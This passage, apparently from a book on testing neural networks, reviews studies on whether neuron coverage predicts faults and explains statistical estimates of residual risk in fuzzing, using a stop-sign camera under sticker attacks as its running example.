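Tests of eight networks with two attacks and four activation thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and the fault rate. Only two were strongly positive, and both came from the same network under the same attack. Of the 33 that were negative, only one was strong (−0.83), and most were weaker than −0.3. The results are therefore better evidence that higher coverage doesn't help find faults than that it makes them harder to find.

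The method may also have produced some of the negative correlations. On average, attacks succeeded on 65% of images when the extra term had no weight, and on 35% at the highest weight. A search with two goals usually does worse on each than a search for that goal alone, so almost any unrelated second goal could have lowered the success rate. The experiment shows that pursuing coverage makes attacks less effective, but not that a test set which happens to have high coverage is a bad one.

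In 44 of the 64 results, higher coverage also went with less natural images, according to automatic measures of image quality. The network's predictions often became less varied too, because some classes activate more neurons than others and the search drifted towards them. For the stop-sign camera, a coverage-seeking tool could produce hundreds of strange images, all of which the network misclassifies as the same sign.

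### Test sets of equal size

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues compared only test sets of equal size. They used nine combinations of network and data, including two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each combination and attack, they drew 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), mixing ordinary and attacked inputs in random proportions. They then checked whether coverage rose with the share of attacked inputs.

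Higher coverage usually did not find more faults under the five criteria that count neurons or parts of their ranges. Chen and colleagues compared coverage with the share of attacked inputs for 29 pairings of a network with an attack. K-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least moderate strength (0.4 or more) in only one pairing, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong-activation coverage did best of the five, with at least a moderate correlation in 5 pairings and a weak one in 9. The general result was the same when they used the share of inputs that the network got wrong instead of the share of attacked inputs.

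Surprise coverage, which measures how far the activations are from those of the training data, did better. The version based on statistical likelihood had at least a moderate correlation with the share of attacked inputs for five of the nine combinations. Its results were especially good for the two steering networks, Dave and Chauffeur. The attacks on these were simple: one covered random parts of the image and the other changed the light at random. These are the correlations for test sets of 1,000 images:

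| Criterion | Dave, parts covered | Dave, light changed | Chauffeur, parts covered | Chauffeur, light changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.19 | −0.86 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| k-multisection | −0.03 | −0.43 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Top-k | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Boundary | 0.43 | −0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Strong activation | 0.53 | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

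On the Dave network, strong-activation coverage rose when the test set contained more partly obscured images and fell when it contained more images with altered lighting, so a tester could not tell from a rise in coverage whether the test set had become harder or easier for the network. Only surprise coverage rose clearly with both kinds of attack on both networks.

But surprise coverage depends heavily on its upper limit, which excludes irrelevant images, such as a picture of an apple in a test of a sign classifier. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the highest value in their data, then lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the correlation fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08, depending on the attack. For one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85. The lower limit presumably removed many of the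 attacked images, so test sets with more attacked images had fewer images left to count.

Someone testing the stop-sign camera would have to choose this limit before knowing how high a successful sticker's surprise score would be. Even with the right limit, the correlation shows only that surprise coverage changes when the tester adds existing attacks to the test set. It doesn't show that searching for higher coverage would find a new attack.

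The correlation also depended on the type of attack. For the same CIFAR-10 network, strong-activation coverage correlated at 0.72 with the share of attacked images when they came from FGSM, a fast attack that changes every pixel in one step. The correlation was only 0.14 for CW, which keeps the change as small as possible. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM tends to move images further from ordinary ones, which drives more neurons out of their usual range. Strong-activation coverage might also respond better to a sticker on a stop sign than to CW, because a sticker is a large, visible change, but this experiment didn't include printed stickers.

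### Counting causes instead of errors

A success rate counts every error equally, even when many errors have the same cause. Suppose one set of 100 stop-sign images produces 60 errors, all caused by the same sticker seen from slightly different angles, and another set of 100 produces 12 errors with 12 different causes. The first set has a success rate of 60% and the second 12%, but the second exposes more weaknesses.

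In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) counted each group of similar errors as one fault. They described each misclassified image by its correct and predicted classes and by its visual features, which they extracted with VGG-16, a separate network trained on ordinary photographs. They then used an algorithm to find dense clusters of similar errors. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it grouped most of the 9,270 errors into 85 clusters.

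To check whether the clusters correspond to separate causes, the researchers took the ten largest clusters for each of two networks, retrained the network on 85% of the images in one cluster at a time, and tested it on the remaining 15%. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. So the clusters are reasonable stand-ins for separate faults, although fixing one fault also partly fixes others.

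They then drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 ordinary test images, without any attacks, and compared coverage with the number of clusters each set reached. Seven criteria, six combinations of network and data, and five set sizes gave 210 correlations, of which only 18 were positive and statistically significant. Chance would produce about five if coverage and faults were unrelated, so the connection may be real in a few cases, but no criterion showed it consistently. K-multisection coverage had the most, with 5 out of 30.

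Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a better predictor in the images themselves. Geometric diversity uses the VGG-16 features and doesn't require running the network under test. Each image becomes a row of numbers in a table V, and the diversity of the set S is:

G(S) = determinant of (V × V transposed)

Diversity is the squared volume of the shape that the images' feature vectors span. Suppose each image has only two features. Images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a diversity of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, because they point in more similar directions. Two identical images have a diversity of zero.

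Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of network, data and size, but the correlations were modest. For four of the six combinations of network and data, they were between 0.25 and 0.39, and even a correlation of 0.39 would explain only about 15% of the variation in the rankings. Diversity and neural coverage were largely unrelated, with a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 comparisons.

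These results call for some caution because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the clusters, so a set spread widely across those features might reach more clusters almost automatically. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by clustering all the test images, including those classified correctly. Sets that reached more of these general clusters did not contain more faults, which makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain error rate, so diversity's advantage depends on counting clusters.

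The networks were also unusually weak. The digit classifier with 85 clusters had an accuracy of 87.85%, compared with 98.68% for the same design in the study by Chen and colleagues. An accurate network makes far fewer errors on a random set of images, so diversity might predict faults less well for a mature stop-sign classifier.

### Retraining on the tests

Developers often use the errors they find as extra training data. If coverage identifies valuable tests, networks retrained on high-coverage images should improve more. Yan and colleagues tested this in 2020. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adding a collection of larger satellite images.

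Both teams used DeepHunter, a fuzzing tool that alters images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. They kept the altered images that raised coverage and that the network got wrong, then added them to the training data in stages. At each stage they retrained the network and measured its quality, for example by how often adversarial examples fooled it. Coverage rose at every stage, but none of the quality measures improved steadily.

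Yang and colleagues retrained one group of networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and, as a control, another group on misclassified images that did not. None of 11 quality measures differed significantly between the groups, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The test could have missed a small advantage, but the images that raised coverage weren't clearly more useful for retraining.

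They also compared DeepHunter with PGD and FGSM, two gradient-based attacks that use the network's internal values to calculate which pixel changes increase the error fastest. Both attacks fooled the networks significantly more often than DeepHunter did, which supports the objection Li and colleagues had made three years earlier.

One result favours the coverage-guided tool, DeepHunter. Networks retrained with gradient-based attacks were significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's images than before. Retraining on DeepHunter's images also did not repair the errors that gradient-based attacks found. The two approaches seem to find different weaknesses, so a developer who uses only the more productive one will leave some unrepaired.

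Yan and colleagues had suspected that DeepHunter's rotations and blurring caused the difference, since gradient-based attacks change only pixel values. Yang and colleagues tested a version of DeepHunter restricted to changes such as brightness, contrast and noise, and the errors it found were no easier to repair. But this doesn't show that coverage explains the difference, because even the restricted version makes different changes from PGD, and the images that raised coverage were no better for retraining than those that did not. A fairer test would compare DeepHunter with a tool that makes the same changes at random and ignores coverage. The practical lesson for the stop-sign camera is to test ordinary changes in the image as well as computed patterns, whether or not anyone measures coverage.

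### A test on an object detector

The networks discussed so far assign one answer to a whole input. Pavlitskaya and colleagues instead tested an object detector, YOLOv3, on finding people in crowded scenes. They used CrowdHuman, a collection of about 19,000 images, and altered the images with ordinary changes, such as contrast and scale, and with Daedalus, an adversarial attack.

An altered image counted as a bug if detection became much worse than on the original. They measured this with average precision, which takes into account both missed people and false detections:

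(average precision on the altered image) ÷ (average precision on the original) ≤ α

An altered image counts as a bug if the ratio of its average precision to the original image's is below a limit α, which the tester chooses. For example, if α is 0.5 and average precision drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.375 and the image is a bug. In some runs, Pavlitskaya and colleagues also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original, measured by neuron coverage, boundary coverage or strong-activation coverage.

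The method found several thousand bugs. Retraining the detector on them improved its precision by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of robustness. But Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the coverage condition contributed to the improvement.

The condition is an imperfect test of coverage guidance because it compares each altered image only with its own original. Suppose a clean street scene activates 1,000 neurons and the altered one activates 1,100. The altered image meets the condition even if earlier tests have already activated all 1,100. A tool that kept only images activating neurons no earlier test had activated would choose a different set, and might do better or worse.

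### Should a good criterion rank attacks highest?

The 2023 study that introduced NLC, a measure of how widely activations vary, tried to evaluate coverage criteria in a new way. It ranked several test sets by quality in advance, then checked whether each criterion put them in the same order. NLC matched the ranking best. The study also reported that NLC guided test generation better than other criteria did. Kim and colleagues criticise other parts of the study but consider the test-generation part properly designed.

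NLC's designers assumed that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than the ordinary test set because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues object that finding faults is different from covering a network. In ordinary software, a single test can expose a bug while running only a small part of the program, and a large test suite can run nearly all of it without a failure.

A set of 200 close-up images of stop signs, each with a sticker that fools the perception system, would have a fault rate of 100%. But it would not test the system on speed limit signs, distant signs or night scenes, so a coverage criterion should give this set a low score. This weakens some of the evidence against coverage, because a low correlation between coverage and attack success may only mean that coverage measures breadth. It equally weakens the early evidence in favour, which relied on coverage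 rising when researchers added adversarial examples.

Slightly altered images that a network still classifies as before can reveal faults in a different version of that network, although NLC's designers also assumed that such images make a poor test set. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption with 101 mutants, copies of a CIFAR-10 network into which a tool had inserted faults that imitate developers' mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the mutants. After adversarial changes that left the original network's answers the same, the images exposed 46, possibly because the altered images lie closer to the boundary between two answers.

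A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it is enough to question the assumption that they must be worse. The experiment doesn't directly test the larger argument, because the altered set contained no new successful attacks and the experiment compared mutants rather than coverage. It also doesn't show how many mutants a set of only adversarial examples would expose, or how much of the network that set would cover.

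Kim and colleagues also question the assumption by NLC's designers that 10,000 different test images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of them. They measured the distance between the network's activations on the copies and its activations on the full test set. The activations matched closely when the 100 images were chosen at random, but the distance was nearly 200 times as large when the images came from a single cluster. The comparison therefore depends on which images the tester copies, and on whether diversity means variety as a person sees it or variety in the network's activations.

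### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things:

| Study | What varies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | the network, with the test images fixed | a higher robustness score |
| Dong and colleagues, second analysis | the images used for retraining | a gain in robustness |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | sets of 100 attacked images | more successful attacks |
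| Chen and colleagues | mixed test sets of equal size | a larger share of attacked or misclassified inputs |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | sets of ordinary images, compared at equal size | more clusters of errors |
| Yang and colleagues | the images used for retraining | better quality after retraining |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | the rule for choosing bugs | better detection after retraining |
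| Kim and colleagues | ordinary or altered test images | more mutants exposed |

How well surprise coverage performs depends on which faults are counted. Its likelihood-based version did fairly well when Chen and colleagues compared it with the share of attacked inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between the same measure and clusters of natural errors in only 3 of 30 cases. Both results make sense if surprise coverage mainly detects images that produce unusual activations in the network. Attacked images often do, but a network can also misclassify an ordinary photograph that resembles its training images.

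Criteria that only count active neurons did poorly under almost every definition of a fault, so the choice of definition does not fully explain the results. Neuron coverage had little connection with successful attacks, clusters of natural errors or robustness, and images chosen to raise it did not clearly produce better networks. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

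Measures based on the test images have a better record so far than neural coverage. Besides geometric diversity, Kim and colleagues cite Input Domain Coverage, which counts combinations of image properties, as strongly correlated with fault detection. Both measure variety in the tests without using the tested network's activations. But the evidence for geometric diversity comes from ordinary images, and Input Domain Coverage may discard images of strange printed patterns, so neither result shows that variety helps a tester find attacks on a stop sign.

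For future comparisons, Kim and colleagues recommend using a range of real or deliberately inserted faults instead of adversarial examples alone. No comprehensive collection of real neural network faults exists yet, so inserted faults are the practical choice. Kim and colleagues also suggest building a series of test sets, each containing the previous one, and checking how strongly a criterion responds as the tests improve. Each set is larger than the last, so the effects of coverage and size are hard to tell apart, as in the DeepGauge experiment. To separate them, a tester would also have to add the same number of randomly chosen images at each step and see whether they expose as many faults.

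## What can statistics say about failures the tests did not find?

None of the coverage measures described so far gives the probability that something is still wrong. By treating the tests as a random sample of everything that could happen, statisticians can sometimes estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that one more test drawn in the same way reveals a new failure.

### When every test passes

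Suppose a stop-sign camera passes 3,000 tests in a row. If every test has the same probability p of failing, whatever happened in the others, the probability of 3,000 passes is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. This comes to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A camera that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. For a large number n of tests without a failure, the limit is:

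upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Lowering the limit to one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The same calculation shows that a few tests can rule out little. In 28 combinations of attack and commercial car, the attack failed on all three of Wang and colleagues' drives. The 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is 63% for each combination, so in a few of them the attack might succeed more than half the time.

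The formula requires independent tests. A camera filming at 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but the frames from one approach to a sign are nearly identical. If the frames come from 20 approaches, and the results within each approach are either all correct or all wrong, the tester has only 20 independent tests and the limit is 14%.

A car that remembers signs can also make tests dependent, since it could pass one test because of what it saw in an earlier one. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recommends starting every test from the same state.

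The tests must also come from one fixed distribution. If the supplier updates the network after 2,000 of the 3,000 tests, only the last 1,000 apply to the new version, and its limit is 0.3%.

Finally, the tester needs a reliable way to recognise a failure. If an automatic check misses half of all failures at random, the true limit is 0.2%, not 0.1%. Böhme points out that some kinds of failure may escape a check entirely, in which case the limit doesn't apply to them. For example, a check that only looks for missed stop signs would not detect a sticker that makes the camera report a speed limit in addition to the stop sign.

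### Testing as species discovery

The zero-failure limit treats all passing tests as the same, although some may show behaviour that no other test has shown. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme uses this extra information by comparing testing to ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest finds the common species quickly and misses many rare ones. A test corresponds to an insect, and the kind of behaviour it shows corresponds to a species. Depending on the tester's aim, a kind of behaviour might be a path through a program, a line of code or a type of crash.

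Ecologists often use an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher:

estimated discovery probability = classes seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

The discovery probability is the chance that the next test produces a class not yet seen. If 10,000 tests of the stop-sign camera produce 40 classes that each occur exactly once, the estimated discovery probability is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%.

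To see why this works, we can set aside each of the 10,000 tests in turn and check whether its class appears among the other 9,999. The class is missing only for the 40 tests whose class occurred once, so a further test should show a new class about 0.4% of the time.

Böhme tried the estimate on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes JPEG images. He used the fuzzer AFL and treated each path through the program as a class. After 12 hours and 63.6 million tests, 447 paths had occurred once, which gives a discovery probability of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million tests, only 95 paths had occurred once, which lowers the probability to 0.8 in a million.

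According to the Good-Turing estimate, discoveries became about nine times rarer between the first check and the second. Without such an estimate, testers often look at the time since the last discovery. This was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, which would suggest that discoveries were becoming more frequent.

### From new behaviour to new failures

Most new behaviour is harmless, so the discovery probability can serve as an upper bound on residual risk, but this depends on how the tester defines the classes. Böhme assumes that a failing test belongs to a different class from a passing test that otherwise behaves the same. "Missed the sign at dusk" is then a separate class from "recognised the sign at dusk", so the first failure always counts as new behaviour.

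The bound can fail if the classes are lines of code. In the Heartbleed case, tests could run every line of the faulty code without exposing the bug, so the test that exposed it might not have reached any new lines.

Even with suitable classes, the bound from the discovery probability is often weaker than the zero-failure limit. If all 10,000 tests of the stop-sign camera pass, the zero-failure limit is 0.03%, while the estimated discovery probability is 0.4%. If the tests are independent and the automatic check is reliable, the tester learns more about failures from the zero-failure limit.

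The discovery probability is more useful when results are slow to check, such as when people have to judge whether the car behaved safely. Instead of watching 10,000 recordings, they could watch one from each class. If all the tests in a class are equally safe, any remaining failures must be in unseen classes, which account for about 0.4% of future tests. But the tester has to justify assuming that one recording represents its whole class. This might be false, because a stickered sign could cause a failure even if it looks almost the same as a harmless one.

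### When earlier results guide the tests

Many fuzzers use feedback, saving each test that reaches new code and altering it further. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain that each saved test changes the probabilities of later tests, so the tests no longer come from one fixed distribution. The resulting error in statistical estimates is called adaptive bias.

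Suppose the camera misses a stop sign in one of every million random road images, but in one of every 100 slight variations of a particular faded sign. Once the fuzzer finds that sign and devotes half its tests to variations of it, the failure probability per test rises from one in a million to about one in 200. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the many tests that passed earlier.

Böhme's first experiments, on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, suggested that the Good-Turing estimate works reasonably well despite this bias. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimates designed for testing without feedback are systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls to the allowed risk might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the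 true risk to fall that far.

Researchers have proposed two corrections. The Reset estimator counts only classes seen once since the fuzzer last saved a new test, because the distribution has stayed the same since then. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each saved test, estimates how likely its variations are to show something new, and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each test.

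Liyanage, Lee and colleagues avoid the problem in another way when predicting how fast a fuzzer will find new code. They shuffle the results from a short stretch of the campaign, which removes the effect of their order, and apply the usual estimate to the shuffled data. They repeat this for many stretches and extend the trend to make the prediction. For four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with a standard method from ecology.

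### When one test covers many new items

The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high, because one test may cover hundreds of new items. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) distinguishes the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test covers anything new, from the coverage rate, which is the average number of new items it covers. When one test can cover several items, the Good-Turing formula estimates the coverage rate. If one test in 100 covers something new, and each such test covers 500 new items, the discovery probability is 1% but the coverage rate is 5 new items per test.

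Lee and Böhme illustrate the problem with an imaginary program. After 99 tests, four items have been seen once, and the estimate is 4%. The 100th test enters a rarely used part of the program with about 1,000 items. The number of items seen once rises to 1,021, and the "estimated probability" becomes 1,021%.

Their solution is to count tests instead of items:

estimated discovery probability = tests with at least one item that no other test covered ÷ all tests

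In the imaginary program, three of the 100 tests contain such an item, so the estimate is 3%. The same correction would matter for neuron coverage, because one unusual image of a stop sign might activate many new neurons at once.

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight widely used programs, with 20 fuzzing runs of 24 hours each and feedback turned off. They continued each run for another 24 hours to count how many later tests reached new code. In one run on FreeType, a font library, 425 items had occurred exactly once after the first day, but they came from only 59 tests. When the run continued for as many tests as it had executed on the first day, 58 of the new tests reached new code.

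Across the eight programs, the new estimate's error was typically about one-fifth of the Good-Turing error. It ranged from 2% of the Good-Turing error for the database SQLite to 95% for the image library libpng. A tester who wanted to stop fuzzing SQLite at a discovery probability of 0.1% should have stopped after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after almost six hours.

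Both estimates remain far above the probability of finding a bug. In four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, the Good-Turing estimate was roughly 120 to 3,600 times too high, and the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, but it can lead testers to continue long after the risk has become acceptable.

Lee and Böhme then turned the feedback back on and tested the corrections for adaptive bias. The errors below are geometric averages over the eight programs:

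| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting tests instead of items | about 33 times too high |

The Reset estimator's error is more dangerous because it could lead a tester to stop much too early. Mean Local errs in the safer direction, partly because it assigns a high default value to saved tests that the fuzzer has not yet altered. Neither is accurate enough to support a precise claim about residual risk in guided testing.

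### Estimating how many classes remain

A low discovery probability means that the unseen classes have a low total probability under the test distribution. There could still be many of them, since a total of 0.4% could be divided among 40 classes or 40 million.

Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from those seen once and those seen twice. In a simple version of the Chao estimator:

unseen classes ≈ (classes seen once)² ÷ (2 × classes seen twice)

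With 40 classes seen once and 20 seen twice, the estimate is 40² ÷ (2 × 20), or 40 unseen classes. The statistician Anne Chao intended the estimate as a lower bound, because no sample can rule out a large number of extremely rare classes.

The estimate can be unstable. In Böhme's test of libjpeg-turbo, the formula gave a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The second estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

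In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimators of this kind on the number of code blocks that a given fuzzer could ever reach. For five small programs, they could find the true number by fuzzing until nothing new appeared. Close to that point, six of the seven estimators came within about 15% of the true number on average.

They then ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of six larger programs, and the estimators often predicted what the researchers call false peaks. After one day on the video program FFmpeg, the fuzzer had reached 15,296 blocks, and the seven estimates of the maximum were between about 15,400 and 17,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had reached 22,555. For gif2png, a small image converter, all seven estimates after one day were 486 blocks, which the fuzzer had already reached. By the end of the week, it had reached 506.

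Waiting for coverage to stop growing is not a practical alternative. Liyanage and colleagues also examined week-long runs by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, and coverage leveled off for only one program.

Newer work tries to find out when such estimates can be trusted. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test 12 estimators on large artificial programs. Because the researchers generate the programs themselves, they know which parts a test can reach. They also plan to group the results of real campaigns into longer or shorter time intervals. The choice of interval is arbitrary, so an estimate that changes much with it is unreliable.

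A second plan, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), concerns a proposed signal for when to trust the estimate, which is when the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. If all items were equally likely, this would happen when each had occurred twice on average, and the number still unseen would be half the number seen once. Real items differ greatly in probability, so the plan is to check whether fuzzing with and without feedback gives the same estimate at that point.

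In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues fitted six distributions to the discoveries made while fuzzing seven programs. The Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution fitted best, but its estimates of reachable coverage were no more accurate than those of existing methods.

The studies also disagree on the direction of the error. The 2023 study found that estimates for large programs were too low, while the 2026 study describes existing estimates as often too high. The stage of testing may explain part of the disagreement. For small programs in the 2023 study, estimates started too low, became too high as the fuzzer approached the maximum, and then settled near the true value. A tester who doesn't know the maximum can't easily tell which stage a campaign has reached.

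### Comparing two teams' lists

Capture-recapture is a related method that doesn't need thousands of tests. Biologists use it to estimate the size of a fish population. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Security testers can use the same method by having two teams search for vulnerabilities separately and counting how many both teams find.

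Suppose team A finds ten ways to hide a stop sign from the camera and team B finds eight, with four on both lists. Team B therefore found four of team A's ten vulnerabilities and missed six. If it did equally well on those that team A missed, the four that only team B found should also correspond to six that it missed. The general formula is:

missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both

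Here this gives 6 × 4 ÷ 4 = 6. The teams found 14 vulnerabilities between them, so the estimated total is 20.

The two automotive teams that Tuma and colleagues studied provide a real example, although they listed threats in a design instead of demonstrated vulnerabilities. Six threats were on both lists, six were only on the first and seven were only on the second. The formula therefore gives seven more threats that both teams missed, for a total of 26. On this estimate, the teams' recall was 46% and 50%, well below the upper limits calculated earlier.

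The formula assumes that a vulnerability found by one team is no easier than any other for the second team to find. In practice, some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others, and security testers often use the same tools and read the same papers. Suppose a camera has 10 easy vulnerabilities and 100 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any given easy one and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team finds about ten vulnerabilities, and about six of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 16, although the true number is 110.

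The estimate can also be too high, for example when one team concentrates on stickers and the other on projectors, so that their lists hardly overlap. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

The estimate also depends on when two findings count as the same vulnerability. Team A's sticker might cover the letter S and team B's the letter P. These are two vulnerabilities if the list counts stickers, but one if it counts weaknesses in the network and both stickers exploit the same weakness. In the example with ten and eight findings, a strict rule that yields two matches gives an estimate of 24 missed vulnerabilities, while a looser rule that yields five matches gives an estimate of three. A team that reports such an estimate should therefore publish its matching rule and show how much the result changes under other reasonable rules.

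### Failures too improbable for plain sampling

Testers need about ten million random tests to see a one-in-a-million failure ten times. Böhme suggests that two fields of statistics, extreme value theory and rare-event analysis, might help software testers with such failures.

Extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate the probability of something worse. It needs a measurement of how close each test came to failing, such as the distance at which the stop-sign camera first recognises the sign. Suppose the car cannot stop in time if this distance is below 20 metres. In 10,000 approaches the distance is never that short, but in 100 of them it is below 35 metres. The average for those 100 is 32 metres, which is 3 metres below the 35-metre threshold.

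For many distributions, such shortfalls approximately follow a standard formula once the mark is far enough from typical values:

probability that a shortfall exceeds x = (1 + ξx ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large shortfalls become less likely. (When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).) A failure is a shortfall of more than 15 metres. With the average fixed at 3 metres, the result depends strongly on the shape:

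| Shape ξ | Late recognitions that end in failure | Failures per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.013% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 67 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 173 |

With only 100 late recognitions, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a tester whose best estimate was zero could hardly rule out either of the other two values. All three results are below the zero-failure limit of 300 per million, but they differ by a factor of more than 100.

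The method also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near misses. Böhme cites a 1992 objection by the computer scientist John Rushby to extrapolating from software tests. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can test a few critical points, but software can behave completely differently on two similar inputs. Böhme replies that estimates based on behaviour classes do not need continuity. Extreme value theory, however, needs a smooth tail. Rain and dirt might gradually shorten the recognition distance, but a computed sticker may hide the sign altogether, and late recognitions in rain cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

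Rare-event methods change how testers choose the tests, then correct for the change. In importance sampling, testers focus on conditions in which they expect failures. Suppose heavy rain at dusk accounts for 1% of approaches to stop signs, but testers use it for 1,000 of their 2,000 tests. They see ten failures in those 1,000 tests and none in the rest. A failure rate of 1% in 1% of approaches adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure probability. With plain sampling, they would have needed about 100,000 tests to see ten such failures.

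But the extra tests at dusk provide no information about other conditions. The 1,000 tests without a failure in those conditions are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.3%, 30 times the estimated contribution from rain at dusk. Importance sampling saves effort only if the testers have guessed correctly where the failures are.

Another method, multilevel splitting, searches for a failure in stages. Testers run 1,000 simulated approaches and keep the 100 in which the camera recognised the sign latest. They generate 1,000 new approaches that are at least as close to failure, keep the worst 100 again, and repeat. If they reach a failure after five stages, its probability is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000, and they have found it with about 5,000 tests.

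Like guided fuzzing, splitting saves promising tests and builds on them. Unlike guided fuzzing, it also tracks how probable each stage is under the original distribution, so the final estimate can allow for the guidance. For this to work, the new tests at each stage must follow that distribution as closely as possible among tests that are equally close to failure. This is difficult even in a simulator. Splitting can also miss failures that have no near misses leading up to them. These failures can lie in isolated regions of a program's input space, which Böhme compares to islands with their own species.

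### A sampling plan for the stop-sign camera

All the experiments in this section used ordinary programs, so it is an inference that their methods would work for a stop-sign camera. A tester would first have to define a test, a distribution and a set of behaviour classes.

Each test could be a complete simulated approach to a sign, which avoids counting similar frames as separate tests. The tester could draw the weather, light and speed from records of ordinary driving. There are no comparable records of how often attackers use each method, so the tester would have to choose the distribution of attacks. For example, the tester could pick a medium and a public network at random, then run a published attack on that network from a random starting pattern.

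The choice of which distribution to sample matters most, because a limit on the failure rate applies only to that distribution. If a tester draws 10,000 sticker patterns at random and the camera passes every time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, but only for random patterns. Patterns computed by an attack algorithm come from a different distribution and need their own sample. Even then, the limit applies only to the tester's algorithm, and a real attacker may use another.

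Each behaviour class could combine what the camera reported, the distance at which it first recognised the sign, and whether the car stopped. Four possible reports, ten distance bands and two outcomes would give at most 80 classes. Including the outcome keeps failures and passes in separate classes.

The number of classes strongly affects the estimate. With two classes, "stopped" and "did not stop", no class occurs exactly once in 10,000 passes, so the estimated discovery probability is zero. The tester could instead use patterns of neuron activity as classes. When Ma and colleagues counted top-k patterns in the VGG-19 network, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, so 4,998 patterns must have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate would then be 99.96%, even if the network had classified every photograph correctly.

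The tester should therefore choose the classes before seeing the results, and each class should differ from the others in a way that matters for safety. If experts watch several recordings from the same class and disagree about whether the car behaved safely, the class is too broad.

Adaptive bias is easier to avoid than to correct. A team that can run 10,000 tests could use 7,000 for a guided search that improves its stickers from one test to the next. It would fix the failures it found, then freeze the camera software and the procedure for generating stickers. The remaining 3,000 tests would be independent draws from that procedure. If the camera passed them all, the team could report a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for stickers generated this way, under the driving conditions it had sampled. If the camera failed any of them and the team changed the software again,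 it would need a new set of 3,000 tests.

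## Does a low failure probability limit an attacker?

The zero-failure limit and the Good-Turing estimate apply only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. An attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail and can discard every attempt that doesn't work, so a low failure probability offers protection only if something makes that search difficult.

### One in a million

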